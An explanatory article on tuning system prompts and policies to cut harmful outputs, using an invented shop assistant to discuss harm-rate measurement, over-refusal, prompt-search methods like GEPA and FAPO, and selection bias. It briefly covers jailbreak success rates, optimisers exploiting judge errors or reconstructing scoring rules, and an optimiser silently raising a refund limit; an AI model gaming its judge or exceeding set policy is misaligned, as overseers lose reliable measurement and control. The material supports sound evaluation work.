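# Tuning system prompts and policies to reduce harm in language model deployments, and testing that the reduction is real

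## What is being tuned, and what does measured harm mean?

A large language model is a program that answers text with text. Its weights (the numerical values set by training) and the text it is given determine how it behaves. Organisations that build products on such models (deployers) write part of that text, called the system prompt. It comes before the user's message and specifies the model's role, which tools it can call, how to format a reply and what to refuse. Many deployers rewrite these instructions to try to make harmful responses rarer, and they need measurements to tell whether harm really fell. Some now leave the rewriting to software that scores one version after another.

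Safety language makes up little of a typical system prompt. For *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 vendors. Their keyword classifier assigned roughly 58% of the words to tools and protocols and roughly 5% to safety policy. These shares are rough estimates, since the classifier got only 35 of 48 sampled blocks right. They still matter for safety tuning because a rule about when a tool may run can prevent or cause as much harm as a sentence about dangerous content.

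### Instructions, weights and filters

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) represents a deployment as r = f_θ(s, u), where a model f with weights θ takes the system prompt s and the user's message u and returns a response r. Further training changes θ, while rewriting the system prompt changes only s. An output filter is a separate classifier that runs after the model has responded. It reads the message and the response, estimates the risk, and replaces the response with a stock refusal if the estimate passes a threshold. The filter can only withhold a bad answer, while an instruction in the system prompt may lead the model to write a better one.

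Deployers often cannot change a model's weights. According to Abdulkadir, this is because the model is a managed service or because internal governance and infrastructure rule the change out. OpenAI is also withdrawing fine-tuning, which lets customers train some of its models further on their own examples. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and even active customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Teams with the hardware and staff can still train models whose weights are openly released.

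A tuned system prompt also has limited authority, because it works only within the range the model's developer has left open. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users see system prompts, describes a ranking in which the developer's rules stand above the deployer's prompt. The deployer usually outranks the user. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a 2024 statement of how its models should behave, gives the deployer's message precedence when the two conflict.

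### A support assistant and its policy constraints

Consider an invented online shop with a customer-support assistant. The assistant may answer a question, look up an account, issue a refund or escalate to a person. Together these steps form a workflow, a fixed sequence of model calls, tools and checks that handles a request. The shop writes policy constraints for it, which are rules on what the model or a step may do, must refuse, must check or must hand to a person:

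- Answer from the shop's help pages, and refuse to reveal another customer's address or orders.
- Before looking up an account, ask for the order number and the e-mail address on the order.
- Refund up to €100 within 30 days of delivery, and only after a successful lookup in the same conversation.
- Escalate every larger refund, and every report that a product has injured someone.

Real policies read much like this. Under the telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for support agents, the agent must deny requests that go against the policy and may transfer a user to a human only when the request falls outside what the agent can do. The order of steps matters a lot. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which builds on that benchmark, separates tools that only read records, like the shop's lookup, from tools that change them, like its refund. A wrong lookup may do no damage if the assistant says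 nothing about it, but a wrong refund has already moved money. For this reason, *Beyond IVR* (2026) scores support agents on whether they followed the prescribed sequence of actions, while earlier benchmarks scored them on whether they reached the goal.

Correct behaviour is also more varied than "comply or refuse". *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 customer-service cases. In 71 the agent must approve or refuse by rule, in 34 it must escalate, and in 10 it must verify identity before acting. In another 12 the customer misremembers something and the record contradicts them, and in 5 the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing.

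### The harm rate

Let p stand for one complete set of instructions, the system prompt together with all policy constraints. The true harm rate of p is

$$R(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim M_p(x)}\,[\,J(x, y)\,]$$

A user prompt x is drawn at random from a population D, and the model M responds once under the instructions p. A judge J, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels the prompt and response 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. R(p) is the share of 1s over infinitely many repetitions. The response y is random too, because models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next. In a workflow, y includes the tool calls, so a response with a polite message is still harmful if it also refunds an impostor.

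Nobody can observe R(p) directly. The shop can only take n test prompts, collect one response to each, and average the labels:

$$\hat{R}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i)$$

If 12 of 400 test messages draw a harmful response, the measured rate is 3%, but the true rate could well be 2% or 5%.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, set the problem up in the same way. They use "loss" for the score of a single response and "risk" for a property of the losses over the whole population, the simplest being the average. Where a judge gives graded scores, they can also bound the average loss of the worst-served users, which a good overall mean can hide. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply the distinction between estimate and population quantity to attack success rates, the harm rates on deliberately hostile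 prompts. They argue that two measured rates support a conclusion about relative safety only if the population quantities behind them are comparable. Often they are not, because R(p) depends on four choices made before measurement starts.

The population of prompts is the most visible of these. Abdulkadir tested one system, the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct with no safety instructions or filter, on several kinds of prompt and used the same classifier to judge every response. The classifier labelled as harmful 48% of the responses to malware requests, 98% of the responses to jailbreak prompts (messages written to get a model to break its rules), and 42% of the responses to benign prompts, probably partly because it flags too much. The shop would see a similar spread between its ordinary traffic, mostly about parcels, and messages from people who want refunds they are not owed. Test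 sets labelled "harmful" can also contain harmless prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten published "harmful" prompts on political activities and found that a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

Even with a fixed set of prompts, the measured harm rate depends on how they are weighted. Suppose the shop tests 900 parcel questions, 9 of which get harmful responses, and 100 account requests, 10 of which do. The harm rate is 1.9% if every request counts equally and 5.5% if each category counts equally. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks evaluators to state which weighting they used.

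They should also state what counts as harm. The same paper distinguishes between a breach of policy, a mere failure to refuse, useful help towards a prohibited goal, and a completed harmful task. If the shop's assistant promises an improper refund but the payment step blocks it, the assistant has breached policy without completing a harmful task. The response adds to the harm rate if harm means a policy breach, but not if it means a completed harmful task.

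The choice of judge is separate from the choice of definition, since two judges with the same written definition will still disagree. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 responses from the model Llama 3.1 8B to each of 876 harmful prompts and had language models label them as refusing, partly complying or complying. Labels varied across samples for 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with a second. A search that exploits a judge's errors is a larger problem, and belongs with the question of whether to trust the judge at all.

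That so many labels changed also shows why the number of responses per prompt matters. A team can average the labels from repeated responses, which gives a steadier estimate of the same R(p). Or it can count a prompt as harmful if any of K responses was harmful, which measures the chance of at least one harmful response in K tries. If each response has a chance q of being harmful, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^K. With q at 1%, it is close to 10% for ten tries and reaches 98% for 392 tries, the number used in a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss. They also took 160 published prompts and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response succeeded. The original study had reported 31% for single responses, with a slightly different judge. The any-of-K figure is reasonable when the concern is a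 fraudster who can ask fifty times, but it isn't comparable with a one-response figure.

### Over-refusal

A harm rate of zero is easy to get, because the formula for R(p) has no penalty for refusing or escalating every message. Suppose the shop replaces its system prompt with an instruction to answer every message with "I can't help with that". If the model obeys, and the judge treats a bare refusal as harmless, every J(x, y) is 0 and so is R(p). An instruction to escalate everything has the same effect, but leaves the staff to handle every message.

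Over-refusal means declining or watering down a legitimate request. In an example OpenAI gave in 2024, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model says it cannot help. To measure over-refusal, an evaluator needs a separate set of legitimate prompts and calculates the share that the model refuses. The result also depends on how refusals are counted. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts direct and indirect refusals, as labelled by a language model. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with stock refusal phrases. This takes less computation but will tend to miss an answer that begins helpfully and then leaves out everything useful. Some refusals are correct, as when the shop's assistant follows its policy and declines an €80 refund to somebody who cannot name the order. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents,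 has its judge distinguish over-refusal from refusal that a policy or a missing approval justifies.

Abdulkadir's study used a poor proxy for over-refusal, the share of benign prompts whose responses the classifier flagged as harmful. The refuse-everything prompt would score very well on that measure, because a refusal contains nothing to flag.

There is evidence that changed instructions tend to move both kinds of refusal together. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put eight families of system prompts, each at three levels of clarity, in front of 13 models while holding the user requests fixed. They borrowed two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that turns a proportion into its position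 on a normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here d′ measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and c measures reluctance to refuse, whatever the request. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2.56. If a new prompt raises the refusal rate for unsafe requests to 95% without changing d′, the rate for safe requests must rise to about 18%.

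The results came close to that picture. As instructions went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback rule, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, so the models became more likely to refuse, while d′ hardly moved (2.36, 2.35, 2.41). The kind of prompt affected d′ much less, and less consistently, than it affected c. These results are tentative because the judge was a small model that agreed with a human rater on 69% of a sample of 105 responses, the three frontier models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests per condition, and the prompts were simpler than a deployed workflow. Still, when a rewritten prompt cuts the harm rate, a general rise in refusals is the explanation to rule out before concluding that the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

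### Search, validation and held-out sets

Since the measured rate is an average over particular prompts, it matters how else those prompts have been used. Suppose the shop has 1,000 past messages. It gives 500 to the prompt optimiser, the program that writes, scores and selects candidates (versions of the instructions) while the model's weights stay fixed. The optimiser may use every failure in these 500, called the search set, to write new candidates. The shop then compares the finished candidates on another 200 messages, the validation set, and picks one. These 200 messages don't influence the wording of any candidate, but they do determine which one is chosen. The validation set is therefore part of the tuning, and selection bias makes the winner's score on it look better than it should.

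The last 300 messages are the held-out set, which the shop doesn't use to write or choose instructions. Once the shop has settled on a candidate, it runs the old and new instructions on these messages and reports the result. If the team dislikes the result and goes back to tuning, the 300 become validation messages, and the team needs new ones for the next final measurement.

Labels for these sets vary between papers, so a set's label does not reliably show how it was used. Zollo and colleagues use a single "validation" set both to select prompts and to support a guarantee about them, which is legitimate because their bound holds for all the selected prompts at once. Abdulkadir scored 24 trial configurations on 10 prompts per dataset, then rescored the best five on the full 50. He had also compared all 48 possible configurations on those same 50 prompts. Because he kept no untouched prompts,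 the figures for his winning configuration are validation figures, including those from the second round.

Suppose the harm rate on the shop's 500 search messages drops from 6% to 1%. The shop can then correctly claim that harm fell on the prompts it tuned on, and anyone can verify this by counting 30 harmful responses before and 5 after. Deployers often move from this claim, without noticing, to a second one, that harm fell on new prompts of the same kind. The second claim means that R(p) is lower for the new instructions than for the old over the whole population that the 500 came from. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, between accuracy on the fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider universe is more uncertain, and NIST found pairs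 of models that may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider universe. The shop has even less basis for generalising than an ordinary benchmark user, because its optimiser fitted the instructions to the 500 search messages, so its evidence for the second claim has to come from the 300 messages it set aside.

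## How does a program search for a safer system prompt or policy?

Every prompt optimiser, including the one that fitted the shop's instructions to its 500 search messages, repeats the same steps. It proposes a candidate prompt, runs the model with it, scores the responses, and keeps or discards the candidate. It then starts again from whatever it has kept.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) contains a simple version of this loop. The program runs the current prompt on a training set and collects the wrong answers. A language model then uses the prompt and those answers to write several revised prompts. The program scores the revisions on a validation set and keeps the best. It repeats this process for at most three rounds, then scores the final prompt on a held-out test set.

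Methods differ mainly in how they propose candidates and how they decide which to keep. The rule for keeping a candidate is called the acceptance gate. A loose gate accepts any candidate that beats its predecessor on a few prompts. A stricter gate requires a gain over the original instructions on the whole validation set, or no loss on a second measure such as over-refusal. Stricter gates need more rollouts per decision. A rollout is one pass of one request through the workflow, including scoring, and search budgets are usually measured in rollouts.

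### Combining harm with usefulness

Since a prompt that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero, the score has to include usefulness. Let Û(p) be the share of legitimate test requests that the assistant handles properly under the instructions p, and suppose the shop's search has produced three candidates:

| Candidate | Harm rate R̂ | Usefulness Û |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 82% |
| Middle | 2% | 91% |
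| Lenient | 4% | 96% |

The simplest approach is a weighted sum. The program picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$w\,\hat{R}(p) + (1-w)\,[\,1-\hat{U}(p)\,]$$

With w at 0.5, the scores are 0.095 for Strict, 0.055 for Middle and 0.040 for Lenient, so Lenient scores best. Lenient stays best until w reaches about 0.71, Middle is best from there to 0.9, and Strict is best above 0.9. The choice of weight decides the result, yet few teams could explain in advance why theirs should be 0.75 and not 0.7. Abdulkadir gave malware harm and jailbreak harm a weight of 0.4 each, and flagged benign responses and response time 0.1 each. Under such a score, faster responses can offset a slight increase in harm. He chose the weights by hand, and he expects real deployments to treat the measures as separate objectives or as constraints.

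A Pareto front compares candidates without weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The front consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates. All three of the shop's candidates are on it, but a fourth with 3% harm and 90% usefulness would not be, because Middle is better on both measures. A person or a further rule must then choose among the candidates on the front. A common rule rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 across the front and picks the candidate closest to the ideal corner, where harm is lowest and usefulness highest. That rule picks Middle. The front can also include candidates that a weighted sum would never select. If Middle were useful on only 85% of requests, it would still be on the front, but no value of w would make it win.

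The last form sets a floor under usefulness and then looks for the least harm:

$$\min_p \hat{R}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{U}(p) \ge u_{\min}$$

With a usefulness floor of 80%, the program selects Strict. With a floor of 90%, it selects Middle. This is probably the most practical form for a deployer, because the shop's managers can discuss whether staff could cope with one legitimate request in five going wrong more sensibly than they can discuss the value of w. The floor also rules out the prompt that refuses everything. The drawback is that usefulness above the floor counts for nothing. Strict is 14 points less useful than Lenient and only 3 points less harmful, yet with the 80% floor the program would still select it if the reduction in harm were a tenth of a point.

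### Switching prewritten rules on and off

In the most constrained kind of search, people write all the text and the program only chooses which parts to use. Abdulkadir wrote two snippets against jailbreaks and two against malware requests, each of which could be on or off. He tested the 16 combinations with three output filter settings, for a total of 48 configurations: no filter, blocking at an estimated risk of 0.5, and blocking only at 0.8 (which he labels "strict", although it blocks less).

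Grid search tries every configuration. Testing the 48 configurations on 50 prompts from each of three datasets took 7,200 responses. Each additional snippet that can be switched on or off doubles the number of combinations, so 20 snippets would give more than a million.

Bayesian search tries fewer configurations than grid search. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts how untried configurations would do, and next runs one whose predicted score is either good or very uncertain. It then updates the statistical model with the result. Abdulkadir ran 24 trials with Optuna, an open-source package for such searches, and estimates that this reduced the work by roughly an order of magnitude. That holds for the 720 responses in the trials, but rescoring the best five configurations took another 750, so the whole search needed about a fifth of the grid's responses. The configurations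 it found matched the best ones from the grid.

A search over switches is easy to audit because a person has approved every sentence it can put in the prompt, but it can't find a rule that nobody wrote. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) extends Bayesian optimisation to the text of system prompts.

### Evolving a population of prompts

Evolutionary search keeps several candidates at once. In each generation the program makes altered copies of them (mutation), sometimes combines parts of two (crossover), scores the results and drops the worst. For example, Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, split a prompt into components such as its role, constraints, worked examples and output format, each with a list of allowed values. A mutation changes the value of one randomly chosen component. Their search holds eight candidates, carries over the best three, and runs for two generations.

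With two objectives, the program carries over the Pareto front instead of the top few candidates by a single score. Suppose the shop's program starts a generation with Strict, Middle and Lenient. A mutation of Middle has 2% harm and 93% usefulness, so it replaces Middle. A mutation of Lenient has 5% harm and 95% usefulness, so the program discards it. Crossover might combine the refund rules from Strict with everything else from Lenient. After the last generation, the shop receives a set of compromises and can compare them before choosing one. The drawback is that the program must score every candidate on both harmful and legitimate requests.

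### Rewriting a prompt after reading its failures

A random mutation doesn't depend on why a response was bad, but a language model can often identify the reason by reading the response. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) outlines how this idea developed over several years. APE, one of the early methods, uses a model to generate candidate instructions and scores them. OPRO gives the model earlier prompts with their scores and prompts it to write a better one. The scores show which prompts did worse, but not why. ProTeGi added written criticism of the failures, which the model uses to revise the prompt.

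The request that the program sends to the rewriting model also affects the new prompt. *TextResNet* (2026) instructs the model to look for patterns across a batch of failures, ignore faults that belong to other components, and make the new prompt "stricter than the original". A search that repeats such a request and scores prompts only on harm is likely to drift towards over-refusal.

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) joins written criticism to evolutionary search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe it as follows:

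1. GEPA splits its examples into a feedback set (its search set) and a validation set, and scores the original prompt on every validation example.
2. It picks a parent from the pool of candidates. If the workflow has several prompts, it takes them in turn and edits one.
3. It draws a small random batch, the minibatch, from the feedback set and runs the parent on it, recording the reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
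4. A feedback function returns a score and a written explanation for each result, such as the rubric item that the response failed. Explanations by human graders can go in here too.
5. A language model reads the prompt, the records, the scores and the explanations, and writes a new version of the prompt.
6. GEPA runs the new version on the same minibatch. If the average score has not risen, it discards the version. If it has, the version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
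7. When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

GEPA uses a Pareto front to choose the parent in step 2. This front compares candidates by their scores on individual examples, not by harm and usefulness. For each validation example, GEPA finds the best score any candidate has reached and records which candidates reached it. It then removes dominated candidates and draws a parent at random from the rest, with each candidate's probability proportional to the number of examples on which it reached the best score.

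Suppose the shop runs one iteration with six validation messages instead of 200. A response scores 1 if it is harmless and handles the request properly, and 0 otherwise. The pool holds the original prompt, a version with a better privacy rule, and a cautious version that escalates too much. The last row is the candidate this iteration will produce.

| Candidate | Parcel question | Stranger's address | €80 refund, no order number | €80 refund, valid | €150 refund | Injury report | Total |
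|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Verified (new) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Privacy dominates Original, so the program rules out Original as a parent. Privacy is among the best on four messages and Cautious on three, so their chances of being chosen as the parent are 4/7 and 3/7. A program that always edited the top scorer would never build on Cautious, even though Cautious is the only version that escalates the injury report.

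Suppose GEPA draws Privacy and runs it on four messages from the search set. The assistant answers a parcel question and pays a valid €40 refund. It also wrongly pays two refunds, one to a customer who gave an order number but no e-mail address, and one to a customer who claimed a colleague had already checked their identity. Privacy therefore scores 2 out of 4. The feedback on both failures is: "Refund tool ran without a successful lookup in this conversation." The rewriting model adds a rule: "Issue a refund only after the lookup tool has returned a matching order in this conversation. A customer's statement that someone has verified them does not count."

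On the same four messages, the new version, Verified, stops both bad refunds, but it keeps asking the €40 customer for details they have already given and never pays them. The score still rises to 3 out of 4, so Verified passes the gate, which checks only the average. On the validation set, Verified ties with Privacy at four. Privacy pays an impostor, while Verified frustrates an honest customer, and GEPA treats these failures as equally bad because the shop's score penalizes them equally. If the shop wants harm to count for more, or wants to require a minimum level of usefulness, it has to build that into the score or the final choice.

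The iteration used 14 rollouts, eight on the minibatch and six on the validation set. With the real validation set of 200 messages, a rejected proposal uses 8 rollouts and an accepted one uses 208. A budget of 3,000 rollouts would cover the original prompt, 13 accepted proposals and 12 rejected ones, and validation would use 2,800 of them. Agrawal and colleagues also found that validation used most of the budget, which ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts across their six benchmarks.

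They tested the rule for choosing parents separately on four of those benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B. Drawing parents from the front raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping a shortlist of the best four.

MIPROv2, the main method compared with GEPA in the GEPA experiments, tunes instructions and worked examples together. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that MIPRO fits a Bayesian model to the scores of different combinations and favours those likely to do well. The snippet search uses the same method, except that in MIPRO a language model writes the instructions. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the unoptimised prompts averaged 53.0 across the six benchmarks, MIPROv2 reached 58.7 and GEPA reached 65.2. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter.

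GEPA is not in itself a safety method. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, it found an instruction, full of irrelevant trivia, that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

### Searching over a whole workflow

If the shop's assistant refunds an impostor, the cause may be the wording of the refund prompt, a lookup that returned the wrong order, or a sequence that lets the refund tool run before any lookup. Rewriting the refund prompt is a poor fix for the last two, so some optimisers try to find the step where a failure began, and may add, remove or reorder steps.

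*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the search. The agent first writes a scope contract, which lists whether it may change prompt text, parameters or the structure of the workflow. It then runs the workflow on the training cases and saves the output of each step. A second agent traces the failures to particular steps and classifies each as structural or fixable by a prompt edit. The main agent proposes one change aimed at the largest group of failures, and a third agent checks that the change stays within the contract, leaks no data and does not alter the scorer. FAPO keeps the change only if the validation score improves. It changes parameters or structure only when prompt edits have stopped helping, the contract permits it and the failures point to a structural cause.

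FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. Much of that lead comes from six comparisons in which FAPO changed the structure while GEPA could edit only prompts. The average gain in those six was 33.8 points, which mostly reflects the value of being allowed to change the structure. In the other 12, where both methods edited only prompts, FAPO won 9. The structural gains were also unstable. On an instruction-following benchmark, three trials with Gemma 3-12B averaged 62%, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

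*Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces CE-Graph, which groups failures to decide what to repair. For each failed run, a language model identifies the step that caused the error and briefly describes the error. CE-Graph converts the step and description into a vector, so that similar errors at the same step lie close together, and then clusters the vectors. It asks a language model for several edits to address the largest cluster, each of which must revise a prompt, insert a step or delete one. It tests every edit on K failures from that cluster and applies the one that repairs the largest share. The process repeats until the validation score stabilizes, for at most 20 rounds.

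Suppose 18 of the shop's 30 harmful responses issued refunds without a lookup, 7 revealed an address and 5 failed to pass on a report of an injury. CE-Graph would start with the refunds, since it ranks clusters by size, not severity. An injury report that reaches nobody may be far worse than a wrong €40 refund, so a team using the method to reduce harm would want to weight the clusters by severity. CE-Graph also tests each edit only on requests that failed before, so at that stage it cannot detect whether the edit worsens responses to requests that used to go well.

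The refunds are probably best fixed in code rather than in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues, who build support agents at the bank Nubank, recommend putting fixed sequences of actions into code instead of leaving the order to the model. A few lines of code can block the refund tool until a lookup has succeeded, whatever the customer writes.

A team that edits several prompts has to decide whether to tune them together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, wrote ten prompts for each step of a two-step workflow and scored all 100 pairs on 30 examples, for three tasks and two models. The best prompt for one step did not depend significantly on the prompt for the other in any case. Interactions between the prompts accounted for at most 2.2% of the variation in scores, so tuning each step separately would have done as well. They expect interactions to matter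 more when steps share data or when one step relies on the format of another's output. The shop's refund step fits that description because it acts on the record that the lookup returns.

### Where a person reviews the edits

Full automation is still unusual. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9% of agents used any automated prompt optimisation. Nubank's process is semi-automated. Specialists in each area edit one module at a time, such as the instructions for investigating a missing card, and language-model judges score the new version on real or simulated conversations. The new version goes on to a live test with customers only if its scores hold steady or improve. The bank does use GEPA, but to tune its judges' prompts.

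In FAPO, software both writes the edits and reviews them. A deployer could instead have a person review each edit, or have someone compare the old and new instructions before release. The second option takes much less time, since the person reads one final version instead of every proposal. Human review matters most for edits that change the policy itself. If the shop's usefulness score rewards satisfied customers, an optimiser may raise the refund limit from €100 to €150 because doing so improves the score. The model would then follow its instructions perfectly, but the shop never agreed to the higher limit. A scope contract can bar the optimiser from changing the limit in the first place.

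### When the search beats a simpler method

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compared GEPA with a simpler search in the style of APE. The simpler search shows a language model a few random examples, asks for a prompt, scores the prompt on 15 to 50 validation items and keeps the best so far, without examining failed outputs. On GPT-4.1-mini, both methods averaged 61.1% across six benchmarks, but the simpler search used 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA scored six points higher on questions that require facts from several documents, while the simpler search scored four points higher on a benchmark for keeping private details out of requests to an outside model. These are mostly single runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

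Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared optimised prompts with the plain starting prompt. They ran six optimisation methods, including APE and OPRO but not GEPA, three times each on four tasks with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 72 optimised prompts, 49% scored below the starting prompt. On one task, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. That task required a structured rubric and a particular output format, which the model could produce but didn't unless told to. The methods had only 20 training questions, though many teams have no more.

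Yang and Li reached a similar result with a newer reasoning model, qwen3.8-flash. Four families of optimiser, including GEPA, brought no significant gain, although most of these runs used only 20 held-out examples. Prompt search corrected errors of format and procedure, but it could not supply knowledge the model lacked or make up for a response limit that was too short. Some searches made performance worse. On a financial task, the original prompt scored 0.67, while several runs that began from a rule-based rewrite finished near 0.13. Yang and Li therefore include the original prompt as a candidate in every search and replace it only if a new prompt scores higher. They found one clear gain, with GEPA on gpt-6, but they attribute about a quarter of it to the optimiser reconstructing the scoring rules from the judge's feedback.

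There is less evidence about which edits are responsible when a search helps. Gong and Wen (2026) studied about 20,000 comparisons between successive prompts from three optimisers in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. In their main analysis, only 2 of 60 associations between a kind of edit and a change in accuracy remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On step-by-step tasks, instructions to monitor one's own reasoning were associated with gains of about six points, and redundant information with losses of about the same size. Because the optimisers chose when to make each edit, neither figure shows that the edits caused the change.

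Almost all of these audits measured accuracy, not harm, so their lessons apply to harm only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for procedural rules. The shop's model can look up an order before paying, and it fails to do so only because its instructions don't require it, much like the model that could produce the right format but didn't. Rewriting the instructions should help there, but it is unlikely to help with forged receipts if the model cannot tell them from real ones.

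Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest a cheap way to check whether a full search is worth paying for. A team writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts, scores them on 20 fresh questions, and continues only if the best one beats the original by more than two points. The test costs about $5. It separated the one promising task from the other three in their data, but they derived the test from those same data. With 20 yes-or-no labels, one changed answer moves the score by five points, and the best of 20 candidates will often be ahead by that much through luck.

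## Why does the winning prompt look safer than it is?

Suppose the shop's optimiser has written 20 candidates, all with a true harm rate of 10%, and none is safer than the original instructions. The shop scores them on 100 messages and keeps the one with the fewest harmful responses. By luck, that candidate will probably show a rate of 4% or 5%, but on new messages its rate will be about 10%. This happens even if nobody cheats or makes a mistake.

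A gain can also shrink because the optimiser has written answers or narrow rules into the prompt that help only with cases it has seen. The two causes leave different traces. Text fitted to the search set raises the score there, but does little for a validation set made up of other cases, while luck in the choice inflates the validation score. If the search score is much better than the validation score, fitted text is the likelier cause. If the validation score is much better than the held-out score, luck is. (A search that exploits the judge's errors is a separate matter, since that false gain survives on fresh prompts as long as the same judge scores them.)

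### Luck in the choice

A candidate with true harm rate R, scored once on each of n prompts, has a standard error of √(R(1−R)/n). For a rate of 10% and 100 prompts this is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points, so a single candidate will typically show something between 7% and 13%. If the 20 scores are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of them lies on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

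$$10\% - 1.87 \times 3\% \approx 4.4\%$$

An exact calculation, which allows only whole numbers of harmful responses, gives 4.8% for the winning prompt. The original instructions still show 10% on average, because nobody picked them for their score. The shop would report that it had more than halved the harm rate, even though the true rate had not changed.

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.16 for 5 to 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. Using more test messages reduces the bias, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. With 400 messages instead of 100, it halves, and the best of 20 candidates shows about 7.2%. The bias is largest when the candidates are nearly equal. If one candidate had a true rate of 1% and the others 10%, it would almost always win, and its score would be close to its true rate. A candidate that is worse than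 the original can also win by chance. With independent scores on 100 messages, a candidate with a true rate of 12% shows fewer harmful responses than an original at 10% about three times in ten.

In practice the shop would run all 20 candidates on the same 100 messages, which makes the scores correlated and the bias smaller. Suppose 86 of the messages are harmless under every candidate, 6 draw a harmful response under every candidate, and each of the other 8 has an even chance of drawing one. Each candidate still averages 10%, but the candidates can now differ only on 8 messages, so the standard deviation of their scores is 1.4 points instead of 3, and the best of 20 scores about 7.5%. If this set of messages is easier than usual, every candidate scores better, and so do the original instructions. That effect cancels when the shop compares old and new instructions on the same messages, but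 not when it compares the winner with a rate measured on last month's messages.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, build this pairing into their estimate of the gain that luck alone produces:

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

Here k is the number of candidates, and σ_Δ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the original's. Examples on which the two score the same lower σ_Δ. The formula is only a guide to the order of magnitude, and it overestimates. For 20 candidates, the factor √(2 ln k) is 2.45, but the exact multiplier is 1.87. Candidates in a real search are also revisions of one another, so 20 of them count as fewer than 20 independent tries.

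They tested the idea on two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt. SkillOpt edits a document of advice that accompanies the prompt, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. For each run with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, they took the difference between the winner and the original on each example, subtracted the average gain, flipped signs at random and kept the best of k simulated candidates. They repeated this 20,000 times to estimate the distribution of gains that luck alone would produce. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, and MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems. All gains are in points.

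| Run | Candidates | Validation examples | Gain from luck: median (95th percentile) | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 2.6 (4.6) | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 5.9 (9.1) | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 6.2 (9.8) | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 1.9 (4.9) | +6.0 | +4.4 |

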